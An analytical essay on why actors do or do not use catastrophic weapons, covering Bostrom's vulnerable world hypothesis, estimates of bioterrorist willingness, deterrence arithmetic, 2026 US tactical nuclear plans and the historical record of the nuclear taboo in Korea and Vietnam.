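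An analyst facing something like easy nukes should mainly count the people with access, because with so many, it hardly matters what the typical person wants. Bostrom notes that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear attack would choose to, we need not worry much when only a handful are able. For a safe first strike, the incentives matter most, followed by the attitudes of a few governments. Bostrom thinks this situation would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

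### How small chances add up

Suppose N actors have access to a technology, each has the same chance p of using it in a given year, and their decisions are independent. Each actor holds back with probability 1 − p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The values of p below are only illustrations.

| Actors with access | Yearly chance that each one uses it | Yearly chance that at least one does |
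|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Each person in the third row is a thousand times less dangerous than each of the nine states in the first, but the group is about ten times more dangerous than the nine states combined. Cutting access from 100,000 people to 10,000 lowers the risk to about 1 percent, roughly the level of the nine states. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, similarly argues that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone with a very rare set of motives grows thousands or millions of times larger.

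When the risk is low, making people less willing to attack reduces it as much as restricting access does. If each of the 100,000 people became half as likely to act, the yearly risk would fall from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. But in the last row, where we expect ten attacks a year, halving p would only lower the chance of at least one attack from 99.995 to 99.3 percent.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 percent, because we do not know how many people in the residual it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the residual contains 10,000 people, and the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the residual to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has about a 7.5 percent chance.

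### When decisions are not independent

In practice, decisions to attack often influence each other or have a common cause. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five to more than fifteen a year in the 2010s, and individuals with no connection to a group carried out half of them. News coverage can also inspire copycats, although COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or ISIS more interested in biological weapons.

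Suppose attempts come in waves. In nine years out of ten, the 100,000 people in the table have no interest in attacking. In the tenth, something inspires them, and each has a ten-in-a-million chance of trying. The long-run average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year falls from 9.5 to 6.3 percent, while the chance of two or more rises from 0.5 to 2.6 percent. The formula therefore overstates how many years will have an attempt and understates how many attempts those years will have.

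States' decisions are even less independent. India and Pakistan would face the same crisis in the same week, and if one used a nuclear weapon, the other would become far more likely to do so. Assuming that each of nine states independently has a 0.1 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon gives a tolerable estimate of the chance of a first attack, but a very poor estimate of how many states would join in.

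Access and willingness are also connected. Righetti assumes that each year 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus to cause an epidemic, compared with 0.03 per million other science graduates and 0.01 per million of everyone else. Experts are more aware of the option, and people are more likely to attempt something if they expect to succeed. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. If Righetti is right, applying the experts' rate to the whole population would greatly overstate the danger. But a technology that made success easier would probably also make more people willing to try.

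Finally, the formula counts people as if each could act alone. If an attack takes a team of five, a willing person has to find four others, and any of them might go to the police.

### Aum Shinrikyo, a willing group that mostly failed

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had members who were willing to carry out mass attacks. In March 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had also tried biological weapons. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, it failed in ten attempts to attack with anthrax and botulinum toxin, despite its wealth and scientific expertise.

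Counting the people killed by a group's weapons can understate its willingness to use them. Aum's biological weapons killed no one, yet Bostrom thinks that Aum and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them. Counting attempts can overstate how many groups are willing, because ten attempts by one cult are evidence of a single very determined group and tell us little about how many others there are.

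### Why fewer steps favor small groups

The difficulty of an attack determines which willing actors we need to worry about. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* observes that only states and state-like organizations can build nuclear weapons, but one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. It is harder to say who could build biological weapons. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked in *Who Should We Fear More* whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot.

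One model represents an attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. Actors' resources follow a *power law*, meaning that weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with its resources along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off near certainty. The steps are independent, so an actor's chance of completing the chain is the product of its chances at each step.

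A simpler version with invented numbers shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose there are 10,000 small groups, each with a 10 percent chance of passing any step, and ten states, each with a 90 percent chance. If all of them try, we can expect this many successes:

| Steps in the chain | Successes by small groups | Successes by states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
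| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

Each extra step cuts the small groups' successes by 90% and the states' by 10%. When an attack takes many steps, the attacker is therefore likely to be a state, even though small groups are far more numerous. If a new tool removes a few steps, small groups quickly become the greater danger.

My table leaves out willingness because I assumed that everyone tries. If each small group were ten times more likely to try than each state, small groups would still be the greater danger at four steps, but not at five.

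*Who Should We Fear More* also covers the case where some steps are harder than others, and the hardest step does the most to limit who can succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in causing a global biological catastrophe is so much harder than the others that only a well-funded program designed to do harm could manage it. If so, making the other steps easier would barely change who could cause such a catastrophe. His argument does not cover smaller attacks.

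Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since complained that AI companies focus too heavily on a lone terrorist with a virus and that threats from states and terrorist groups get too little study. Mauroni quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Whether rarity shows unwillingness

Bioterrorism is extremely rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that it makes up 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks. Sceptics see this as evidence that hardly anyone wants to do it. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and a bomb or an assassination usually serves them better. Many also prefer methods that have worked before.

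The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom. He writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups have become more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs, poison or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none.

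Hanson's point is good evidence against the claim that such a trend is already under way, but weaker evidence about inventions that nobody has made yet. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies making ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to turn up. That dispute is about which technologies are possible, so knowing exactly how many people are willing to use them would not settle it.

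The usual reply to the argument from rarity is that biological attacks are difficult. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes their rarity mostly to technological limits and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The Soviet Union worked on genetically engineered smallpox that was contagious and incurable, but the post estimates that a state is about as likely to release such a weapon deliberately as to use nuclear weapons deliberately, and that an accidental release is more likely. By its own account, the post relies heavily on intuition.

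Counts of attempts give some support to both sides. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 130 of which involved biological agents. That is a lot of attempts for so few deaths, but most of these people were not seeking mass casualties. After looking at detailed cases, Righetti estimated that in thirty years there were about two cases involving science graduates who might have tried to start an epidemic if they could.

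About eight ricin cases have become public in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Public records probably miss many attempts, because the police do not announce every plot they stop. Some of the experts Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin.

The behavior of people who already have the means to kill many others is better evidence of willingness, because difficulty cannot explain their restraint. Airline pilots could kill hundreds of people on any working day and almost never do. Righetti guesses that attempts to cause an epidemic are at least ten times rarer than mass murder by pilots, mass shootings or serial killing. He also estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology. If Ivins was the only one to attack in 25 years, the rate is about 0.3 per million a year, the same as Righetti's figure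 for this group. One case cannot support a precise estimate, and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, could not have started an epidemic.

The sceptics seem right that very few capable people want to do this, but that is reassuring only while few people are capable. Even at Righetti's much lower rate for ordinary science graduates, 0.03 per million, ten million capable people would mean a one-in-four chance of an attempt every year. He estimates that AI able to coach novices through the work could raise the number of capable people from about 89,000 to nearly a million if nobody took further precautions. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, partly because he assumes that willingness among non-experts would double.

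Willingness is among the least certain numbers in his calculation. When he surveyed biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters about willingness among science graduates, their answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million a year, though he suspects some misread the question. He estimates that, without the AI coaching, the chance that some capable lone actor will try in a given year is 1 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 8 percent. He thinks government agencies may be able to narrow that range because they have records that outside researchers cannot see.

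## Checking whether fear of retaliation restrains use

A willing actor may still hold back because it expects the victim, or the victim's allies, to hit back. Deterrence works when the damage an attacker expects from retaliation is greater than its gain from attacking. If p is the probability of retaliation, D the damage it would do and G the gain, the attacker holds back when:

p × D > G

The chance of retaliation therefore has to be higher than G/D. Suppose the gain is 10. If retaliation would cause 1,000 in damage, any chance above 1 percent is enough. If it would cause only 50, the chance has to be above 20 percent.

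All three numbers are the attacker's own estimates, so a bluff can deter him if he believes it, and a government with a thousand missiles can fail to deter him if he thinks it would never fire them. The gain includes whatever he would lose by doing nothing. A leader who would gain 10 by attacking but lose 200 by waiting has 210 at stake, so if retaliation would do 1,000 in damage, it takes a 21 percent chance of retaliation to stop him.

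### Heavy damage or a believable threat

Strategists have long disagreed about whether p or D matters more. Goddard and Larkin call these the cost mechanism and the credibility mechanism, and complain that recent research treats them as a single fear of retaliation even though the two can lead to opposite predictions.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz emphasized the damage nuclear retaliation would do. He thought nobody needed complicated calculations to see that an attack that might provoke it was folly. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, called nuclear weapons an "existential" deterrent, meaning that their existence is enough to deter. If D is large enough, p hardly matters. Robert Powell made a similar point more formally, arguing that as war becomes more destructive, a state's threats need less credibility to restrain its enemy.

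The economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* is about how leaders can convince an enemy that they would carry out a threat. Herman Kahn and Colin Gray wanted the United States to invest in defenses to make its threats more credible, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat of nuclear war from a country that expects to survive one.

Raising D, the threatened damage, can lower p, the perceived chance of retaliation. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration threatened to answer aggression with massive nuclear retaliation, and critics objected that this would leave the United States to choose between surrender and suicide. Suppose Moscow saw a 0.5 percent chance that Washington would risk its own destruction over a small attack on an ally. With D at 1,000, the expected damage would be 5, less than the gain of 10 from attacking. American strategists later developed smaller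 nuclear options to make the threat more believable.

Few experts doubted that China would retaliate for an attack on its mainland, but some worried that too few of its long-range missiles would survive a first strike.

Threats of retaliation are hardest to make credible when the fighting is far from home. In the speech *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Pentagon policy chief Colby (2026) warned that an opponent fighting near its own borders may care more about the outcome than Americans do. An opponent that believes it cares more will probably expect Washington to back down.

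Schelling's best-known answer was that a threat can leave something to chance. A conventional war might become nuclear without any leader choosing suicide, and that possibility gives the enemy a reason to stay out. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram modeled how this risk affects military planning. Extra conventional forces shift the balance of power, but they also change how long a war lasts and therefore how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is. In his model, accounting for that risk may mean a state needs larger conventional forces to deter an attack.

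### Why a safe first strike makes fear dangerous

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, fear alone could push two peaceful states into war. The invented numbers below show how a second-strike capability changes this. They are one government's losses in a crisis, and its rival faces the same choices and losses.

| Situation | Government's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
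| Neither side has a second-strike capability | Wait | 0 | −1,000 |
| | Strike | −10 | −500 |
| Both sides have one | Wait | 0 | −1,000 |
| | Strike | −1,000 | −1,000 |

In the first situation, a government that strikes alone destroys the rival's forces and loses almost nothing. If both strike at about the same time, each destroys some of the other's missiles on the ground, so both lose less than a government that waits and gets hit.

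Peace is still the best outcome for both, but waiting is the better choice only for a government that is almost sure its rival won't strike. If q is the chance that the rival will strike, a government that waits loses 1,000q on average, and one that strikes loses 10(1 − q) + 500q. Striking has the smaller average loss once q is above about 2 percent. The rival can do the same calculation. If it suspects that the first government's estimate of q is close to 2 percent, it has a reason to strike too, which makes the first government's fear more justified.

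With second-strike capabilities, a state that strikes first loses 1,000 whatever its rival does. Waiting is better unless the rival is certain to attack, in which case it is no worse. Trager (2024) builds a formal model on the same idea in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. In that model, the incentive to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects of the other.

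Real arsenals can fall between these extremes. Suppose a government would lose 1,000 if only the enemy struck, 800 if both sides struck, and 600 if only the government struck, because its strike would destroy some of the enemy's missiles. Striking would then lower its expected loss if the chance of an enemy attack were above 75 percent. A government would rarely be that sure of an attack, but it might be in a bad crisis with faulty warnings.

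American planners call this aim *damage limitation*, and it has long shaped the size of the US arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that pursuing it makes nuclear war more likely, because Russia or China might launch early in a crisis if they thought they were about to lose their missiles. According to The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), Colby fears that in a regional war, with little time to decide, one side could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack.

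### Smaller and more accurate warheads

Cost and credibility lead to opposite predictions about *precision* nuclear weapons, which combine low explosive power with accurate guidance. The Minuteman III, America's main land-based missile, carries 300-kiloton warheads, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Half of them would land within 120 to 200 meters of the target. A bomber crew can set the B61-12 bomb to 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons, and half of these bombs may land within five meters of the target.

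A less powerful warhead can destroy a missile silo if it lands close enough. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that an American attack on China's silos with Minuteman missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, while precision weapons might reduce the number to as few as 700. The estimate assumes the warheads explode in the air, which produces less fallout than explosions on the ground. A small warhead used on a city would still kill huge numbers of people.

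These weapons affect two decisions, one of which is the enemy's decision whether to attack. If the enemy would gain 10 by attacking and sees a 0.5 percent chance of a reply that does damage of 1,000, the expected damage is only 5, so the threat doesn't deter it. A 40 percent chance of a reply that does damage of 50 would deter it, because the expected damage is 20.

The other decision is the owner's. If the owner believes a small strike would bring only a small reply, it too expects damage of 50 instead of 1,000. A 5 percent chance of retaliation, which was more than enough to restrain it when it expected damage of 1,000, is then far too low.

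William Perry, a former US defense secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine a situation in which he would recommend a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilization. That same year James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said that precision could make the weapons more usable.

Whether precision weapons make nuclear use more or less likely depends partly on which side is more tempted to strike first. If their owner would never start a nuclear war, they mainly make its threat to retaliate more believable. The answer also depends on whether a small strike would bring only a small reply. Kennedy doubted it, and said in 1962 that nobody could prevent escalation after the first nuclear weapon was used. No war has tested this, because Japan, the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, had none.

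Accurate weapons can also bring back the danger that a state will think it can safely strike first. If it can hit every enemy silo without killing millions, it may be tempted to try, and an enemy that expects this may fire first. Scott Sagan, Allen Weiner and others who want the United States to aim more discriminately have therefore urged it to rule out striking first as well.

### The Pentagon's plans for limited nuclear war

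In August 2026 the US government announced that it wanted more such options. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, previewed a review of nuclear strategy at a conference in Omaha on August 5. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, expects the review to recommend more types of *tactical* nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield and have shorter ranges and smaller yields. NBC News reported that the review would also put less emphasis on damage limitation.

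Colby questioned the credibility of the existing large-scale nuclear options, saying they could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, lead the president to refuse to use them. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Correll argued that a greater variety of weapons would "raise the threshold" for any adversary thinking of using nuclear weapons in a regional war. Newsbomb's *Washington Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's coverage, adds that Russia and China have far more low-yield weapons than the United States.

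The Arms Control Association welcomes the retreat from damage limitation but strongly opposes building more tactical weapons. It argues that new options for small strikes would raise the risk of nuclear war, and that the United States already has enough of them. The B61-12 bomb and the W76-2, an eight-kiloton warhead for submarine missiles, are already in service. A new air-launched cruise missile is going into production, and the navy plans to have a nuclear cruise missile for its ships or submarines by 2032. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley object that leaders may see such weapons as more "usable", according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*.

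Supporters of a larger arsenal criticize the plan for the opposite reason. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), they think a threat to use a small weapon is believable only if the state making it would also win a larger exchange. Otherwise the enemy can escalate and leave the United States with no good reply. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert, told Breaking Defense that the review postpones deciding whether to seek such an advantage over Russia and China at the same time.

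A lot depends on whether Washington would use these weapons to begin a nuclear war or only to answer an attack. Neither official made this clear. They said US policy would not change, and that policy allows first use in extreme circumstances. Liang notes that a 2022 report by Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and arms factories. Later in August, Colby denied that he wanted to emphasize regional nuclear weapons more and said he expected no radical changes, according to Calea Europeană's *Pentagon*. He thought the decision to use nuclear weapons at all mattered more than the type of weapon.

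If he is right about that, the case for new types is weak. An adversary who doubts that a president would use a W76-2 probably doubts the president's will, and a third or fourth small warhead would do little to change that. The case is stronger if adversaries think the existing weapons could not reach the battlefield in time. The government will not publish the review, but it must send Congress a summary 60 days before changing its guidance. Markey and Merkley have asked for a classified briefing and for answers by December 15, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

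### Counting wars between nuclear states

Statistics cannot directly show what restrains nuclear use, because only one country has ever used nuclear weapons, in one war. Researchers have studied whether nuclear weapons prevent wars and smaller clashes, which is relevant because a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a conventional one.

Researchers usually check whether fear of retaliation restrains use by comparing pairs of states. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons. It also found that war and smaller disputes are more likely when only one state has them.

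The first finding was far too strong. Rauchhaus's results implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller traced this figure to a computational error and repeated the analysis with methods they considered more suitable. They found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars and had about as many smaller clashes as other pairs.

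Deterrence could still work despite the "not significantly less likely" result, because even a strong effect would be hard to detect. There are few nuclear states, and war is rare between any two countries. The nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and all the nuclear pairs since 1949 add up to roughly 1,500 years of coexistence. If each pair would fight one war every thousand years without deterrence, we would expect only one or two wars in that time, with a 22 percent chance of none. India and Pakistan did fight one, in 1999.

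Researchers also disagree about pairs with only one nuclear state. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs, but no more war. They attribute the extra conflict to states taking on wider interests after they get the bomb, rather than using it for protection while they attack stronger neighbors. According to a 2023 reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, Bell and Miller had pooled very different pairs of states. Allowing for those differences made the extra aggression less certain, but there was still a robust deterrent effect, as other states were less likely to start disputes with nuclear-armed ones.

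Researchers also disagree about threats meant to make an enemy give something up, rather than to stop it from attacking. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 such threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than other states. A likely reason is that few governments would believe a rival would destroy a city over a disputed island. Doing so would also badly harm the rival's own interests, even if nobody retaliated with nuclear weapons.

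Kroenig (2013) defended the rival view that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win nuclear crises because it has less to fear from escalation. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) think both sides have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies do not properly account for how states choose their confrontations. For example, if weak countries give way before a nuclear state has to threaten them, most recorded threats will be against stubborn opponents, and nuclear weapons will look less useful than they are.

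### The stability-instability paradox

Rauchhaus thought his results supported the *stability-instability paradox*, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. If neither side can safely start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a small conventional one.

Fear of nuclear retaliation could deter an invasion but not a border raid. Suppose an invasion would gain the attacker 50 and carry a 20 percent chance of a nuclear reply that does damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 200, so the attacker does not invade. A raid would gain only 2, but the victim would be very unlikely to risk its own destruction over it. If the chance of a nuclear reply is 0.1 percent, the expected damage is 1, and the raid is worthwhile.

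Trager's model supports the same conclusion. When one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, conventional war becomes much less likely, presumably because any fight might turn nuclear. Making nuclear forces safer could therefore make conventional war more likely, though that harm would be small compared with the nuclear war it helps to prevent.

The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs had no more low-level clashes than other pairs. But Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies got mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight without confronting each other openly, for example by arming each other's enemies. They found nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to fight this way.

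### Three conventional attacks on nuclear states

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks smuggled deep into Russia and hit bombers at several air bases. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated about 20. Russia's doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

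A few weeks earlier, India had attacked Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. In four days of fighting, each country struck the other's air bases. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defense minister then denied there would be one. Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, nearly 200 ballistic missiles that October, and more than 500 in June 2025.

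The attackers must have thought a nuclear reply was very unlikely. If the gain from attacking was 10 and the damage from a nuclear reply was 1,000, they would have had to put the chance of a reply below 1 percent. Ukraine may have accepted a higher chance, because it was already fighting for its survival and the bombers were launching missiles at its cities. These cases are strong evidence that merely having nuclear weapons doesn't deter all serious attacks, but weaker evidence about invasions, because none of the three attackers tried to conquer its enemy or destroy the enemy's whole arsenal.

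It is harder to tell why the nuclear-armed states that were attacked held back. Pakistan's restraint is the clearest case for deterrence, because India could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had none, but Russia had to consider how the United States and its allies would respond. Iran had none either, so fear of nuclear retaliation explains little about Israel's restraint. Israel also had little to gain from a nuclear strike, because its air force was already hitting targets across Iran with conventional weapons.

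### Where fear of retaliation explains little

Deterrence is weak when the victim may not know whom to punish. Suppose a victim would certainly retaliate against an attacker it identified, doing damage of 50, but has only a one-in-ten chance of identifying the attacker. The expected damage is 5, so an attacker who stands to gain 10 goes ahead. Doubling the severity of the retaliation would raise the expected damage only to 10, which equals the gain. Raising the chance of identification to three in ten would bring it to 15, enough to deter the attack. Identifying the attacker is much harder after a pathogen release or a computer attack than after a missile strike, because satellites and radar can usually trace a missile's launch point.

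Deterrence also fails against people with nothing left to lose. D is the extra damage that retaliation would cause, so a ruler who expects to lose power and die whatever he does has little more to fear. Some strategists want precise nuclear weapons so that the United States can threaten dictators personally. That threat may deter a dictator who feels safe, but if he thinks an attack on him has already begun, it gives him a reason to use his weapons. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would be even harder to deter.

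Countries without nuclear weapons are the most important gap in deterrence by retaliation, because nuclear states have fought them so often. An analyst can check whether the non-nuclear country in each war had a nuclear-armed ally that might have retaliated. Iraq had none in 1991.

The fear of setting a precedent for later nuclear attacks is hard to test because it applies to every possible target. If the eventual damage from a precedent is 1,000, a leader who sees just over a 1 percent chance of that damage will give up a gain of 10. Another leader might give up the same gain because he thinks nuclear weapons are wrong. The two would behave identically, so researchers can tell them apart only from records of what leaders said and wrote in private.

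## Checking whether a norm restrains use: the record of the nuclear taboo

A norm can keep a leader from using nuclear weapons in several ways. He may believe a nuclear attack would be wrong. He may have no moral objection but expect allies, voters and neutral governments to turn against him. Or a nuclear attack may be so far outside what governments do that none of his advisers suggests it.

| How the norm restrains | What private records should contain | When the restraint should fail |
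|---|---|---|
| Belief that use is wrong | Leaders reject an attack even when told it would work and cost little. | Someone with different beliefs takes office. |
| Fear of blame | Leaders count the anger of allies and voters as a cost, and may resent it. | The attack is worth more than the blame, or others would approve of it. |
| Settled habit | Nobody raises the option, or someone does and the meeting moves on. | A crisis or a new weapon makes people ask the question afresh. |

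Habit is the hardest to detect, because people who don't mention nuclear weapons at a meeting may find using them unthinkable or may have no need for them.

Tannenwald distinguishes the nuclear taboo from the record of non-use. The taboo is a belief about behavior, so years without a nuclear attack cannot prove that it exists. She treats a taboo as an especially strong norm, one that people associate with danger and expect to suffer for breaking. She concedes that the early norm against nuclear weapons was weaker, although some officials already called it a taboo.

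Scholars also disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. According to Goddard and Larkin, Harald Müller thinks it cannot, while Montgomery and Carpenter compare nuclear use to killing, which most people forbid but many accept in self-defense. In 1996, the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake.

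### A norm about the weapon or about its victims

The nuclear taboo is a norm against using a particular weapon, which makes it distinct from non-combatant immunity, the norm against attacking civilians. In Vietnam, the United States did not use nuclear weapons, but the war killed an estimated 3.6 million Vietnamese. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) reports that in three years of one bombing campaign, the United States dropped more bombs on Vietnam than had fallen on all of Europe in the Second World War. Concern for civilians therefore does little to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, later thought that small nuclear strikes on ports, bridges and railways might have killed fewer people than the war did.

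Tannenwald thinks the taboo may have made conventional bombing easier to accept. Once people put nuclear weapons in a separate category of "weapons of mass destruction", they may be less critical of weapons outside it.

### Finding cases that can tell a norm from self-interest

To test whether a norm restrains nuclear use, we need cases in which nuclear weapons would have helped, retaliation was unlikely and leaders still refrained. If only material interests mattered, we would expect those leaders to have talked in private about targets, stockpiles, costs and the risk of a wider war. Some of them should also have said that a nuclear attack would be wrong, or that others would think so, if a norm mattered too.

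Complaints about the norm from people who wanted to use nuclear weapons are especially good evidence that it restrained use, because those people had no reason to invent an obstacle to their own plans. Memoirs are weaker evidence, since few retired leaders want readers to think they were willing to kill millions.

Tannenwald also looks at who had to justify their position. In 1945, the few officials who had doubts about using the atomic bomb had to justify theirs. Most leaders who knew about the bomb assumed that the United States would drop it on Japan as soon as it was ready, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive. After the war, 80 percent of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings.

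The test has two weaknesses. First, practical obstacles may result from the norm. A president who dislikes nuclear weapons may never order troops to train to fight with them, and the lack of training will then look like an independent reason for restraint. Second, Tannenwald's documents are American, so they cannot show what Soviet or Chinese leaders believed, and analysts should be cautious about applying her findings to Moscow today.

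### Korea, 1950 to 1953

Five years after Hiroshima, Truman faced possible defeat in Korea when Chinese troops entered the war. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States with it.

Truman's top military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave practical reasons for not using the bomb. They had too few bombs to use any outside Europe, saw few useful targets, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats worried about blame, and in November 1950 a State Department official wrote that even if an atomic attack achieved only what ordinary bombs could, its effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". Later that month, Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under consideration. The British prime minister hurried to Washington, and officials from poorer countries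 suggested that Americans would use the bomb on Asians but not on Europeans.

The claim that there were few targets is weaker than it sounds. Officers tended to find good targets if they favored an atomic attack and none if they opposed it. In March 1951 a research group told General Douglas MacArthur that there were many large targets but that hardly any troops had trained for atomic war. Tannenwald attributes the lack of training partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. But some of the difficulty was real, as exercises that autumn confirmed how hard it was to locate masses of enemy troops in time to bomb them.

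Fear of Soviet entry into the Korean War restrained American leaders at first, but they came to think that Moscow would not risk a world war yet. According to *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, the Arms Control Association's review of Tannenwald's book, she sees moral and political objections as reinforcing the wish to keep the war limited. No one can completely separate those objections from that wish using the Korean War documents.

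Truman seems to have changed his mind about the bomb after 1945. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people in Chinese cities. When the air force found that only an atomic bomb could destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, he refused to use one, according to Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official. Both accounts are recollections, and Truman's aversion had limits. In April 1951 his government authorized General Matthew Ridgway to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

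The records from Eisenhower's presidency are better evidence because they are minutes of secret meetings. His National Security Council discussed using atomic weapons seven times in the spring of 1953. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity was no longer a reason to hold back. Eisenhower called atomic weapons "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on them would have to be destroyed. On March 31, in a remark that stayed classified until December 1996, Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb in the existing state of world opinion.

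Neither man was trying to impress an enemy or the public, and both wanted the norm gone, so their complaints are hard to explain unless the norm was a real obstacle. But in May the council approved a plan to attack China if peace talks failed. Starting the following year, American forces would have used mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches and then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted peace terms within weeks, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have gone through with it. Tannenwald concludes that the norm prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and gave other things time to happen. That is a fair reading, but the minutes do not show that the norm would have held if the war had gone on.

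She found little sign that anyone in these years feared setting a precedent for other countries to launch nuclear attacks. That worry became common only in the early 1960s, when more states seemed likely to get the bomb.

### Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons, though its leaders had repeatedly called the war vital. It had plenty of warheads, some on aircraft carriers in the region. Bundy recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use them.

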